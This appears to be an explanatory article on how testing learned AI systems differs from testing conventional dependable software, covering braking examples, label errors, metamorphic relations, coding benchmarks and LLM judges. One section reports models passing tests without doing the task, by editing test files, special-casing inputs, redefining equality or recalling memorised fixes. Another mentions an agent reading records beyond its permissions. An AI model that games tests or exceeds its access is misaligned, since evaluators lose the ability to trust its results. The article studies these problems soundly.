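# How testing AI systems for correctness and robustness differs from testing conventional dependable software

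## What conventional testing assumes and what a learned system changes

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. Engineers have decades of experience testing programs whose failure can kill people, such as flight controls or reactor shutdown systems. They write down what the program must do before they build it, and they can read the finished code to see how it works. In a learned system, at least part of the behaviour comes from a model, a mathematical function whose internal numbers an algorithm has fitted to example data. Nobody chose those numbers one by one, and in most cases nobody can work out a rule from them. People who test learned systems have borrowed much of their vocabulary from conventional testing, but some of the words now have different meanings.

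### Faults, errors and failures

Conventional testing serves dependability, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines as the ability to deliver a service that users can justifiably trust. A clean record alone does not justify trust, because there must also be reasons to expect it to continue. Dependability includes reliability (correct service continues), availability (the service is ready when someone needs it), safety (no catastrophic consequences), integrity and maintainability. The paper also defines dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so a dependable system may still fail sometimes.

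A failure is a departure from correct service that is visible from outside. It is caused by an error, which in this vocabulary means a wrong internal state, and the error is caused by a fault. Many errors never lead to a failure. When one does, the failure of that component becomes a fault for any component that depends on it, where it can cause another error.

### One braking rule, from specification to repair

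Suppose a car has a radar that measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a written rule requires the brake to engage when that distance is below 10 metres. A programmer implements the rule as one line that compares a stored distance with 10, but the radar reports in feet and the programmer forgot to convert to metres. The missing conversion is the fault. When an obstacle is 8 metres away, the program stores 26 instead of 8, and that wrong value is the error. The brake stays off, which is the failure.

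Whether a test exposes this depends on where the tester puts the obstacle. At 2 metres the stored value is 6.6, still below 10, so the brake engages and the test passes despite the error in memory. At 30 metres the value is 98 and the brake correctly stays off. The error causes a failure only between about 3 and 10 metres. An experienced tester would try 9.9 and 10.1 metres even without knowing about the error, because the specified behaviour changes between them.

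*Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) repeats the standard definition of a test case, which consists of input values, execution conditions and an expected result. Here the input is an obstacle at 9.9 metres, the condition is that the car is moving, and the expected result is "brake on". The brake stays off, so the test fails. The programmer then reads the code, finds the missing conversion, adds it and reruns the tests, including those that passed before, in case the repair broke something. Avižienis and colleagues call these steps verification, diagnosis and correction, with verification repeated at the end.

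The corrected line also makes each passing test stronger evidence. Anyone reading the line can see that it applies the same comparison to an obstacle at 9.8 metres as to one at 9.9, so a pass at one distance is good evidence about the other.

None of this shows that 10 metres was the right number. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 12 metres to stop, so it still hits the obstacle even though the repaired program passes every test that follows from its specification.

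### Three verification tasks

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish requirements from specifications. Requirements describe what should happen in the world (the car does not hit things), while specifications describe how the system will behave to achieve that (brake below 10 metres). Engineers begin with validation, arguing that the requirements would keep people safe, given what they assume about the environment. They then carry out three verification tasks.

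Bloomfield and Rushby use "intent" for the task of showing that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. Engineers should have rejected the 10-metre figure at this stage. Correctness means showing that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification, which is where engineers find the missing conversion. Innocuity means showing that any part of the implementation that does not derive from a requirement has no unacceptable effect. If a program installs an entire mathematics library to get a few trigonometric functions, engineers must show this for the rest of the library.

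Avižienis and colleagues use "validation" for any checking of the specification, which would include part of what Bloomfield and Rushby call intent. With either terminology, the checking depends heavily on understanding the design, because testing alone cannot show that a system achieves the very low failure rates that critical systems need.

### Training a model and testing it on held-out data

To build a model that recognises pedestrians, developers collect images and label each one with the answer they want the model to give. A training program runs the model on the images, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to shrink the gap. It repeats this many times. The finished model may have millions or billions of parameters.

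A high score on the training images proves little, because a model can reach it by storing the answers. Developers therefore hold some data back. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, distinguish training data, validation data for tuning the settings of the learning algorithm, and test data for checking the finished model. ("Validation" here has nothing to do with validating requirements.) They define a model's correctness as a probability:

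E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

In this formula, h(x) is the model's output for input x, c(x) is the true label, and D is the distribution of future inputs. Testers do not have the future inputs, so they estimate E(h) by the share of held-out items for which the model's output matches the label.

A conventional program is correct if it conforms to its specification on every allowed input, so one counterexample shows that it is incorrect. A learned model's correctness is instead a number between 0 and 1, defined for a particular distribution of inputs. A detector's 95% score on images from sunny roads, for example, does not measure its correctness on images from snowy ones.

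### The same brake with a camera

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that combines coded and learned parts. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers published both the system and its safety argument. Its conventional radar logic computes the time to collision with an object ahead and alerts the rest of the system when that time falls below four seconds. For a stationary pedestrian and a car at SMIRK's 70 km/h limit, that is a distance of about 78 metres. Testers can treat this part as they did the 10-metre rule.

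The camera image then goes to a detector with about 7.5 million parameters, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. A second learned component flags images unlike the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. The system brakes if the combined confidence is high enough.

SMIRK's top-level requirement is precise: brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. But no line of code defines a pedestrian. The system relies instead on data from 4,928 simulated scenarios in which eight human figures walk at set speeds and angles. The requirements for the detector are percentages. It must reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A 7% error rate in the line that compares a distance with 10 would mean the code was broken, but it is a tolerable design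 target for the detector, partly because the camera delivers ten images a second. A further target is that in 99% of five-image sequences, no pedestrian within 80 metres goes undetected in more than one image.

The developers also justified the thresholds in different ways. They checked the four-second figure by calculating braking distances. They set the minimum confidence for counting a detection as a pedestrian at 0.448 because the detector met its false-alarm target on the validation images at that value. The number has no other justification, and a retrained model would probably need a different one.

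The team trained the detector on three of the eight figures and used two more for internal tests. The child, the construction worker and the woman in business dress appear only in the final verification data. Engineers from a company that was not involved in developing the model led the work on that data. This is a harder test than shuffling all the images and setting some aside, because it measures performance on figures absent from the training data. But they all walk in clear daytime weather on the same kind of rural road.

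A test case for the detector is an image with a labelled box, and the result depends on how much the predicted box overlaps the labelled one. The team measured overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and required at least 0.5. In one of their examples the overlap was 0.4, so the prediction counted as a false alarm, although a pedestrian was there and braking would have been right. The detector's results are therefore not enough to judge whether the whole system brakes correctly, and the team also tested that system in the simulator.

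Wotawa (2021), in *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation*, argues at the system level that evaluation on held-out data cannot replace further testing. He reports a simulation study of an automated emergency braking function in which 9 of 319 generated test cases ended in a crash. In one, a car ahead brakes, a pedestrian crosses from the left, and the car under test hits a second pedestrian coming from the right. A time to collision of zero means a crash regardless of what is inside the system, so testers could judge every run automatically, and the conventional approach carries over almost unchanged in this case.

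The conventional practice of finding and fixing faults does not transfer well to learned models. A test report on a model usually gives an overall score, and a misread image counts as one error in that score. Jöckel and colleagues argue that a trained model has no equivalent of a fault that someone can locate and fix. If the score is too low, developers have to build a new model and test it on new data, since knowledge of the old test data could influence the rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues do describe bugs, which they look for in the data, the learning program and the underlying software framework. The two positions are compatible. A batch of wrongly labelled images is a fault that developers can correct, but they usually can't trace one missed pedestrian to its cause or be sure that retraining will fix that miss without creating others. Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it was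 for the 10-metre rule, because a small change to an image can change the output a great deal.

The chain from fault to failure still applies where learned and coded parts meet. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the March 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car's classifiers then labelled her variously as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and the object tracker never established a path for her. The unstable labels were failures of the perception components and external faults for the tracker. The learned parts were not the only cause, since the car also combined its sensor data by what Bloomfield and Rushby call a particularly poor method.

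They also conclude more broadly that the verification tasks are infeasible for most learned components, because engineers don't understand the components well enough to show, as the tasks require, that properties hold in all circumstances. The innocuity task is the least feasible. No single parameter of SMIRK's detector derives from a requirement, so the task, read literally, would cover the entire model. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround such components with simpler, conventionally verified guards. This helps only partly with braking, because a guard that checks whether the car is about to hit someone must also detect that person.

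### A map from 2019

Zhang and colleagues drew on 144 papers for their survey and condensed the differences between the two kinds of testing into seven rows.

| Aspect | Conventional software testing | Machine-learning testing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bug may be | Code | Data, learning program, framework |
| Behaviour under test | Usually fixed | Changes over time |
| Test input | Input data | Data or code |
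| Test oracle (what decides whether an output is right) | Developers define it | Developers and labelling companies define it |
| Measures of test adequacy | Coverage, mutation score | Unknown |
| False alarms among reported bugs | Rare | Prevalent |
| Who tests | Developer | Data scientist, algorithm designer, developer |

The table is an early one, and parts of it are out of date. It lists the measures of adequacy as "unknown", which is no longer accurate, as the section on completeness explains. The rows on the oracle and on false alarms need a fuller discussion, which is given in "Deciding whether an output is correct". The entry "changes over time" was always imprecise, because a model whose parameters stay fixed does not drift by itself. The change comes when somebody retrains or replaces the model, which "Repeated runs and new versions" covers.

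The map also predates most work on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code runner. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents, about four-fifths of them from 2025 and 2026. They argue that tests should cover an agent's whole sequence of actions, because an agent can take a harmful step and still give an acceptable final answer.

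### Differences of degree

Tables like this one make conventional software look easier to test than it often is. They compare learned systems with a textbook program that has a complete specification, a known right answer for every test and the same behaviour on every run, but many real programs have none of these.

Testers of conventional software often have no expected output to check against. Zhang and colleagues quote an older remark by Davis and Weyuker that there are programs nobody would bother to write if the answer were already known. Conventional software can also behave differently from one run to the next. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most development faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive: they appear only under rare combinations of internal state and external requests, and testers struggle to reproduce them. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that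 researchers dealt with non-determinism in concurrent and distributed software long before agents existed.

Requirements can also be wrong. The US programme to replace its ageing air traffic control system began with a limit of three seconds of complete outage per year, which a new contract in 1994 relaxed to five minutes. The development failed and wasted $1.5 billion, according to an account that Avižienis and colleagues cite. Bloomfield and Rushby write that many of the worst recent failures, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, arose wholly or partly from interactions between components that each worked as required.

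Conventional software can also lack an oracle, behave differently from run to run or have bad requirements, though learned systems may have these problems more often. The difference in repair is harder to treat as one of degree. An elusive fault in conventional code may take months to find, but it is somewhere in the code, and an engineer who finds it can usually explain the failure and identify other inputs that would have triggered it. When a trained detector misses a pedestrian, developers can seldom explain why or identify other inputs that would cause the same failure.

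## Deciding whether an output is correct

A tester who runs a program needs a test oracle, some way of telling whether the output is right. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people who write about testing usually assume there is one, but that many programs have no oracle, or have one that would take an impractical amount of work to apply. She called these programs non-testable. A program that predicts the stresses in a bridge of a new design is an example, because nobody knows the right numbers beforehand. Weyuker's modest remedies were to write a second program for the same job and compare the outputs, to try simple inputs whose answers testers can work out by hand, or to settle for checking that an output is plausible.

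Almost anyone can decide whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, so developers of a learned system can collect as many individual answers as they can pay for. But they have no rule that gives the correct answer for a new photograph, so testers use substitutes for that rule, all of which misjudge some outputs.

### Two definitions of correctness

A conventional program is incorrect if it produces even one wrong output. Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) illustrates this with a function that takes a date and returns the next one. If the function goes from 28 February 2028 straight to 1 March, skipping 29 February, it is incorrect, however many other dates it gets right. Its developers would still call this a bug even if they decided it wasn't worth fixing.

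For a model, correctness is the probability defined earlier, E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)] for x drawn from D. Zhang and colleagues call the version that testers can calculate "empirical correctness". Given m test items x₁ to xₘ with labels y₁ to yₘ, it is

Ê(h) = (1/m) × Σ I(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

where I is 1 if the output matches the label and 0 if it does not. A detector that matches the label on 930 of 1,000 images scores 0.93, and one more wrong output would lower the score by 0.001. Anyone who says that a detector is right 93% of the time expects about 70 errors in those 1,000 images, so a single error can't refute the claim. A large enough excess of errors can, and how large depends on sampling error, which "How much testing a failure-rate claim needs" deals with.

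The estimate uses the m test items in place of the distribution D, and the label yᵢ in place of the true answer c(xᵢ). Collecting more items reduces the sampling error but not the error caused by wrong labels.

The two definitions differ because developers of AI models have no specification that would let them rule out wrong outputs, so they accept some. Kästner rejects randomness as the explanation, since most models return the same output every time for the same image. Running a cancer detector a hundred times on one scan therefore wouldn't make its diagnosis more accurate.

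E(h) also counts every error equally. If one patient in 2,000 has cancer, a program that always outputs "no cancer" is right 99.95% of the time but misses every case. Testers therefore also report recall (the share of real cancers that the model finds) and precision (the share of its cancer predictions that are correct). These numbers mean little without a standard to compare them with. Kästner writes that 99% accuracy may be exceptionally good for cancer prognosis and terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions, while 10% may be useful in drug discovery if people are willing to sort through the false leads.

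### Whether a model is more like a specification than a program

Kästner goes further and argues that evaluating a machine-learned model is validation rather than verification. In his usage, verification checks an implementation against a specification, and validation checks whether either of them meets the users' needs. Developers turn to machine learning when they can't write the specification, because the problem is too complex or nobody knows the rules. They therefore have nothing to verify the model against and can only check whether it is good enough for the job.

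Kästner compares training a model to requirements engineering. A requirements engineer interviews people and infers rules that would suit them, while a training algorithm infers rules from data. Both generalise from cases, so neither can guarantee the result. On this view, the trained model is the specification. The implementation is the code that runs the model, which tools generate and engineers can test conventionally. Asking whether the training data were representative is then like asking whether the engineer consulted everyone affected. Kästner recommends talking about a model's fit or accuracy instead of using the words "bug" and "correctness".

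The analogy explains why a wrong output is disappointing without violating anything, but it is weaker in other respects. People can read a specification and object to it before anyone builds the system, as an engineer could have objected to the 10-metre figure in the braking rule. Nobody can read the 7.5 million parameters of SMIRK's pedestrian detector that way, and Kästner grants that this makes validating a model harder. A more awkward problem is that a specification is supposed to separate right outputs from wrong ones, but if the detector were its own specification, all its outputs would conform, even when it missed a pedestrian.

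Developers also write specifications for models. SMIRK's detector had to reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres. Checking this is verification in the ordinary sense, because developers set the target in advance and the detector could have missed it. Whether 93% is enough to protect pedestrians is a question for validation. Lewis, Kästner and Wu have themselves proposed fine-grained specifications of model behaviour. The argument therefore seems right about a single image, where no written rule determines what counts as a pedestrian, but too strong as a claim about model evaluation in general.

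### Human labels

The most common oracle for a model is a label, an answer that a person supplied in advance. Comparing outputs with labels exposes every disagreement, including kinds of error that nobody anticipated. But labellers make mistakes, and when a label is wrong, a correct output counts as an error.

Suppose 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong. A model that always gives the true answer scores 97%, because it disagrees with the wrong labels. A model that has learned the labellers' mistakes scores 100%, although it is right only 97% of the time. The test ranks the less accurate model higher, and adding more images labelled by the same people would not change that.

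Wrong labels also explain why Zhang and colleagues described false alarms as prevalent in machine-learning testing. If a model that is wrong on 1% of inputs is tested with the same faulty labels, about 4% of its outputs will disagree with the labels, and the model will be right in roughly three out of four of those cases. This assumes the task has so many possible answers that a wrong output rarely matches a wrong label. As models improve, wrong labels account for a growing share of the errors that a test reports.

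Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. For the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the figure was at least 6%. They searched for labels that trained models confidently contradicted and had crowdworkers check them. About half of those labels turned out to be wrong. The error rates are minimums because the search would have missed any wrong label that the models agreed with. Label errors can also affect how models rank. With corrected ImageNet labels, the small network ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%.

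Some labels are neither right nor wrong. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a bucket of oranges. If the task is to name the main object, "bucket" and "oranges" are both defensible, but the data contain only one. A photograph of a car raises a similar difficulty, since it usually also shows wheels, and "car wheel" may be a separate class. The function c(x) in the definition of correctness gives each input a single true answer, but images like these have more than one defensible answer.

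Because labelling is expensive, testers try to label the inputs where errors are likely. In *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) describe DeepGini, a method that selects inputs for which a network assigns similar probabilities to several classes, so that a person can label those first. This is a sensible way to find errors with less labelling, but it gives low priority to inputs on which the network is confident and wrong, and those errors may matter most.

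### Comparing several systems

Testers still use Weyuker's idea of writing a second program, in the form of differential testing. They give the same input to several systems that are supposed to do the same job and look at the cases where the systems disagree. They don't need labels to start with, so they can use as many inputs as their computers can process.

Comparing the outputs of several implementations works well for testing the conventional code around a model. Developers can run one network on several software frameworks, which should produce the same numbers apart from rounding. Seca reports that a tool called Audee found 26 previously unknown bugs in such frameworks this way. For trained models, the results are harder to interpret. Two detectors may disagree because one is wrong or because the image is ambiguous, so a person still has to check the image. Researchers also use disagreement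 among many different models to find images that may be mislabeled.

Differential testing misses any error that all the systems share. If two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.25% of the time. Comparing them then exposes nearly all the misses, but it exposes none if both detectors miss the same 5%. Marijan and Gotlieb cite a classic 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is at least as much reason to expect shared failures from models trained on much the same data.

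### Metamorphic relations

A tester who doesn't know the right answer to one input may still know how the answers to two inputs should relate. The sine of x equals the sine of 180° − x, so a program that computes sines should give the same result for 40° and 140°. Testers call this a metamorphic relation, and they used such relations to test conventional software before they applied them to models.

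For a model that steers a car from a camera image, an obvious relation is reflection. The tester mirrors an image of a road that bends left, so that the road bends right, and runs the model on both images. If the first steering angle is −12 degrees, the second should be close to +12. If the second is +3, the model is wrong on at least one of the images. The tester does not need to know the correct angle for either image, so any unlabelled road image can be the starting point.

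The tester has to decide how close to +12 the output must be, since a learned model will almost never return exactly that. The relation can also be false. In a country that drives on the right, a mirrored street shows traffic on the left, and a model that steers differently there may be behaving sensibly. A failed test can therefore be a false alarm, so the tester needs to choose images for which the relation ought to hold, such as an empty single-lane road.

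The relation misses more faults than it raises false alarms. A model that always outputs zero passes every mirror test, because zero with its sign changed is still zero. So does a model that steers left on every right-hand bend and right on every left-hand one. Metamorphic tests detect inconsistency, so they can miss a model that is consistently wrong. Adding relations helps, but Marijan and Gotlieb note that writing them is laborious for systems with a large range of inputs.

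Other relations apply to training. Seca lists 21 from the literature, such as changing the order of the training items, renaming the classes, or adding an attribute that has the same value for every item. The tester retrains the model after the change and checks whether the predictions changed as they should. Seca also reports that some relations are necessary properties of the algorithm while others are only what users expect, a distinction that bears on Kästner's argument. If a method should by definition ignore the order of its training data but the order changes the result, the code has a fault, and finding it is verification. If a relation that users only expect is violated, the violation reveals a mismatch between the algorithm and the user, which is a matter for validation.

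This partly supports Kästner. The clear examples of necessary properties concern the learning program, which he already treats as conventional software. People expect the mirror rule for steering to hold, with exceptions they would recognise when they saw them. But once a developer writes the rule down with a tolerance and a list of permitted road types, it is a small specification, and the model can violate it on a single pair of images.

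### Executable tests

When a model's output is a program, testers can run it and use a conventional oracle. This has made programming a popular subject for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, each of the 500 tasks comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to produce a change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set contains tests that failed before the human repair and should now pass. The second contains regression tests, which should pass both before and after the change. The model must pass every test in both sets to complete the task.

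Human experts removed unsuitable tasks when they compiled SWE-bench Verified, with three people reviewing each candidate. The research group Epoch AI later put the share of flawed tasks at 5 to 10%. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks.

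That percentage applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where flawed tests are bound to be over-represented. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, so about 16% of the full set is flawed even if every task outside the audit is sound. If nobody could fairly pass those 82, an honest solver would score about 84% at most. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to distinguish good models from better ones.

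Most of the flawed tests were too narrow. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human programmer chose and that appears nowhere in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Other tests were too broad. In another task, the programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function together, so the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Both flaws arose because the programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair and didn't need them to recognise every other acceptable repair.

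OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little, so that an incomplete repair passes. Engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

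Tests that check too little raise scores, while narrow and wide tests lower them, so the errors can partly cancel and leave a plausible total. The best models had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, so if 30% of its tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

### Passing a test without doing the task

A model can pass some broken tasks by reproducing an answer from its training data. The projects behind SWE-bench Verified are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to test how much they could reproduce. In some cases, all three gave the original repair or details of the task. Gemini 3 Flash gave the new code and the line numbers of the change when prompted with only a task's identification number.

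GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not call for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and it then wrote code that passed. The code works, but the pass is poor evidence that the model could repair an unfamiliar project from a bug report alone.

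Models that can see the tests have more direct ways of satisfying them. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) measures this by altering the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected value by one. No program can then both follow the instructions and pass, so a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks altered this way. Models edited the test files, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, or redefined what it means for two values to be equal. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero. However, hiding tests does not stop models from relying on memory, as with SWE-bench Verified, whose tests are also hidden.

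A model trained on success at passing tests is produced by a process that searches for ways to pass them. The fixed program that a tester normally examines is not, although conventional programmers also sometimes write code to fit the tests. This difference makes a weak test more harmful when evaluating such a model. A gap in the tests for an ordinary program leaves a fault undiscovered, but a capable model may find the gap and produce an answer that exploits it.

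### A language model as judge

Many outputs can't be checked by running them. An email discussion can have many good summaries, so comparing a summary word by word with a reference penalises good answers that use other words. People can judge each summary directly, but as Kästner points out, they have to do so again for every new version of the model. Developers increasingly use another language model to grade the answer as a pass or a fail, sometimes with a rubric or a reference.

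Such a judge makes two kinds of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe it as doctors describe a screening test. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of good answers, the share p that the judge passes is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

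Suppose a judge passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and passes 80% of a model's answers overall. If θ is the fraction of the model's answers that are good, then 0.80 = 0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ), which gives θ = (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%. The raw score was about three points too high. For a model whose true rate is above about 86%, this judge's raw score would be too low. The judge also multiplies differences between models by 0.65, so two models that are truly 10 points apart score only 6.5 points apart.

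To measure the 95% and the 30%, developers need a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The judge therefore reduces human labelling but doesn't eliminate it, and errors in the human labels carry over into the correction.

The correction divides by 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, a difference statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. An error of one point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.65, and 10 points when J is 0.1.

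Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when developers use one calibration for two models. This saves labelling, and Lee and colleagues had shown that a calibration can work for another model if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler had two judges grade answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where the true scores were available. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts made it look 12.7 points less accurate with one judge and 11.5 with the other.

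Correcting both models' scores with a shared calibration made the results worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind Qwen, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. The judges were much better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for Qwen (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than for Gemma (0.09 and 0.18), so a calibration that suited one model was wrong for the other. A different correction, which starts from each model's human labels and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

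The judges did better in mathematics, but the raw scores still put Gemma about four points behind when the two models were practically level. Fiedler's judges and models were not the strongest available in 2026, and a better judge would have a higher J. His results are a reason to measure J for each model under test before trusting a comparison. Language models may still be useful as judges, and for long free-form answers the realistic alternative is often a handful of human opinions.

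### Judging what an agent did along the way

Agents add a difficulty that none of these oracles was built for. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued". The same request can produce different and equally acceptable answers, and an answer that suits a technical lead may not suit a product manager. An expected value is then too strict, while a loose check may let real failures through. (Variation between runs is the subject of "Repeated runs and new versions".)

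One response is to check the state of the world afterwards. If an agent's job was to change a booking, a program can check the database to see whether the booking changed, whatever the agent wrote to the customer. Huo and colleagues mention the benchmarks τ-bench and OSWorld, which work this way. Wotawa judged the braking function similarly, by whether the simulated car crashed.

Checking only the final state misses harmful steps along the way, as Mirto and colleagues pointed out. An agent that approves loans might reach the right decision after opening records it had no permission to read, and only the log of its steps would show that. Huo and colleagues find that developers use separate monitoring tools to inspect such logs when something goes wrong, but rarely turn what they find into automatic tests. Without such a test, the next version of the agent could open the same records and still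 pass.

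## Completeness of requirements, data and tests

Engineers who call their work complete may mean that the requirements cover everything that matters, that the data contain every kind of case the system will encounter, or that the tests exercise enough of the system. Work can be complete in one of these senses but not in the others. The SMIRK team could run every planned test of its pedestrian detector and still learn nothing about how well it detects pedestrians at night, because all of SMIRK's scenes are set in clear daytime weather.

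### Requirements that leave something out

*Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, informally defines a specification as complete if it contains enough information to determine the system's properties fully. The rule "brake below 10 metres" is incomplete because it does not cover the case where the radar returns no reading. A program can find some such gaps by listing every possible input and checking that a rule covers each one. Rushby describes tools built for US missile defence software that checked, among other things, that every item of data had a source and that nothing was still marked "to be done". But such tools compare a document only with itself, so they would not detect that a requirement to brake for cyclists was missing.

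Engineers look for those omissions using hazard analysis, in which they start from possible harms and work out what could lead to them. Rushby recounts a case in which two days of this work on a spacecraft control program of about 1,250 lines turned up a sequence of events that could have destroyed the spacecraft. An independent group had already tested the program and missed it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called HAZOP, in which analysts take each output and ask what might happen if it were late, wrong or absent. They suggest adding phrases such as "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive" for AI. They concede that even the best hazard analysis methods are imperfect and depend on the analysts' skill.

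Hazard analysis carries over to learned systems fairly well, because failing to detect a pedestrian is equally dangerous whatever kind of component fails. But it does not define who counts as a pedestrian, such as whether the term includes someone in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter or a mechanic lying half under a parked car. A programmer would have to write a rule for each of these cases. Developers of a learned detector usually rely on the labelled images to define the category, so a case missing from the requirements ends up missing from the data.

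### Data that leave something out

A conventional program needs no examples to work, so its engineers only have to ask whether their test inputs cover the kinds of input in the specification. For a program that splits text into words, Rushby suggests testing it with no words, one word, several words and a huge number of words, then with very short words, very long words and words with illegal characters. A few inputs can test much of the program's behavior because the code usually treats all inputs of the same kind alike.

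Developers of a learned system can draw up the same sort of list, but they need many examples of each kind for both training and testing. Collecting more data at random fills the gaps slowly. Suppose one road image in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair. A random collection of 10,000 images then has a 37% chance of containing none, and the team needs about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of getting at least one. Teams therefore search for rare cases deliberately or create them in a simulator.

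The list itself can also be incomplete. For example, the categories "pedestrian" and "cyclist" don't clearly cover somebody pushing a bicycle across the road, as the woman killed by the Uber car in Arizona was doing. SMIRK's component for flagging unfamiliar images may detect such cases when they occur, but it doesn't make the data any more complete.

### Statement and branch coverage

Engineers can measure how much of a conventional program their tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests exercise, so full coverage requires one test where the condition of each "if" is true and another where it is false. A small number of tests can often achieve high coverage. Rushby cites an experiment on ten programs with between 12 and 102 branches, in which an average of 12.8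 random inputs per program reached 92.8% of the branches.

A program can have full coverage and still be incorrect. In the braking program whose programmer confused feet with metres, tests with obstacles at 2 and 30 metres cover both outcomes of the only decision, and both pass despite the fault. Coverage also can't reveal that code is missing. If the programmer forgot that radar readings can be absent, the program has no branch for that case, and the tests can reach 100% coverage without including it.

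Where a failure could be catastrophic, the aviation software standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same. Suppose a car should brake if an obstacle is within 10 metres and the car is moving, but the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". MC/DC requires a test with an obstacle within 10 metres and the car stationary, which would expose the error because the program would brake when it shouldn't.

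| Test | Obstacle within 10 m | Car moving | Required | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | brake | brake |
| B | no | yes | no brake | brake |
| C | yes | no | no brake | brake |
| D | no | no | no brake | no brake |

Tests A and D achieve full branch coverage, and the faulty program passes both. For the "or" in the code, MC/DC requires B, C and D. Comparing D with C shows that the obstacle alone can change the program's output, and comparing D with B shows the same for the car's motion. The faulty program fails B and C. For a decision with ten independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

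### Counting neurons instead of branches

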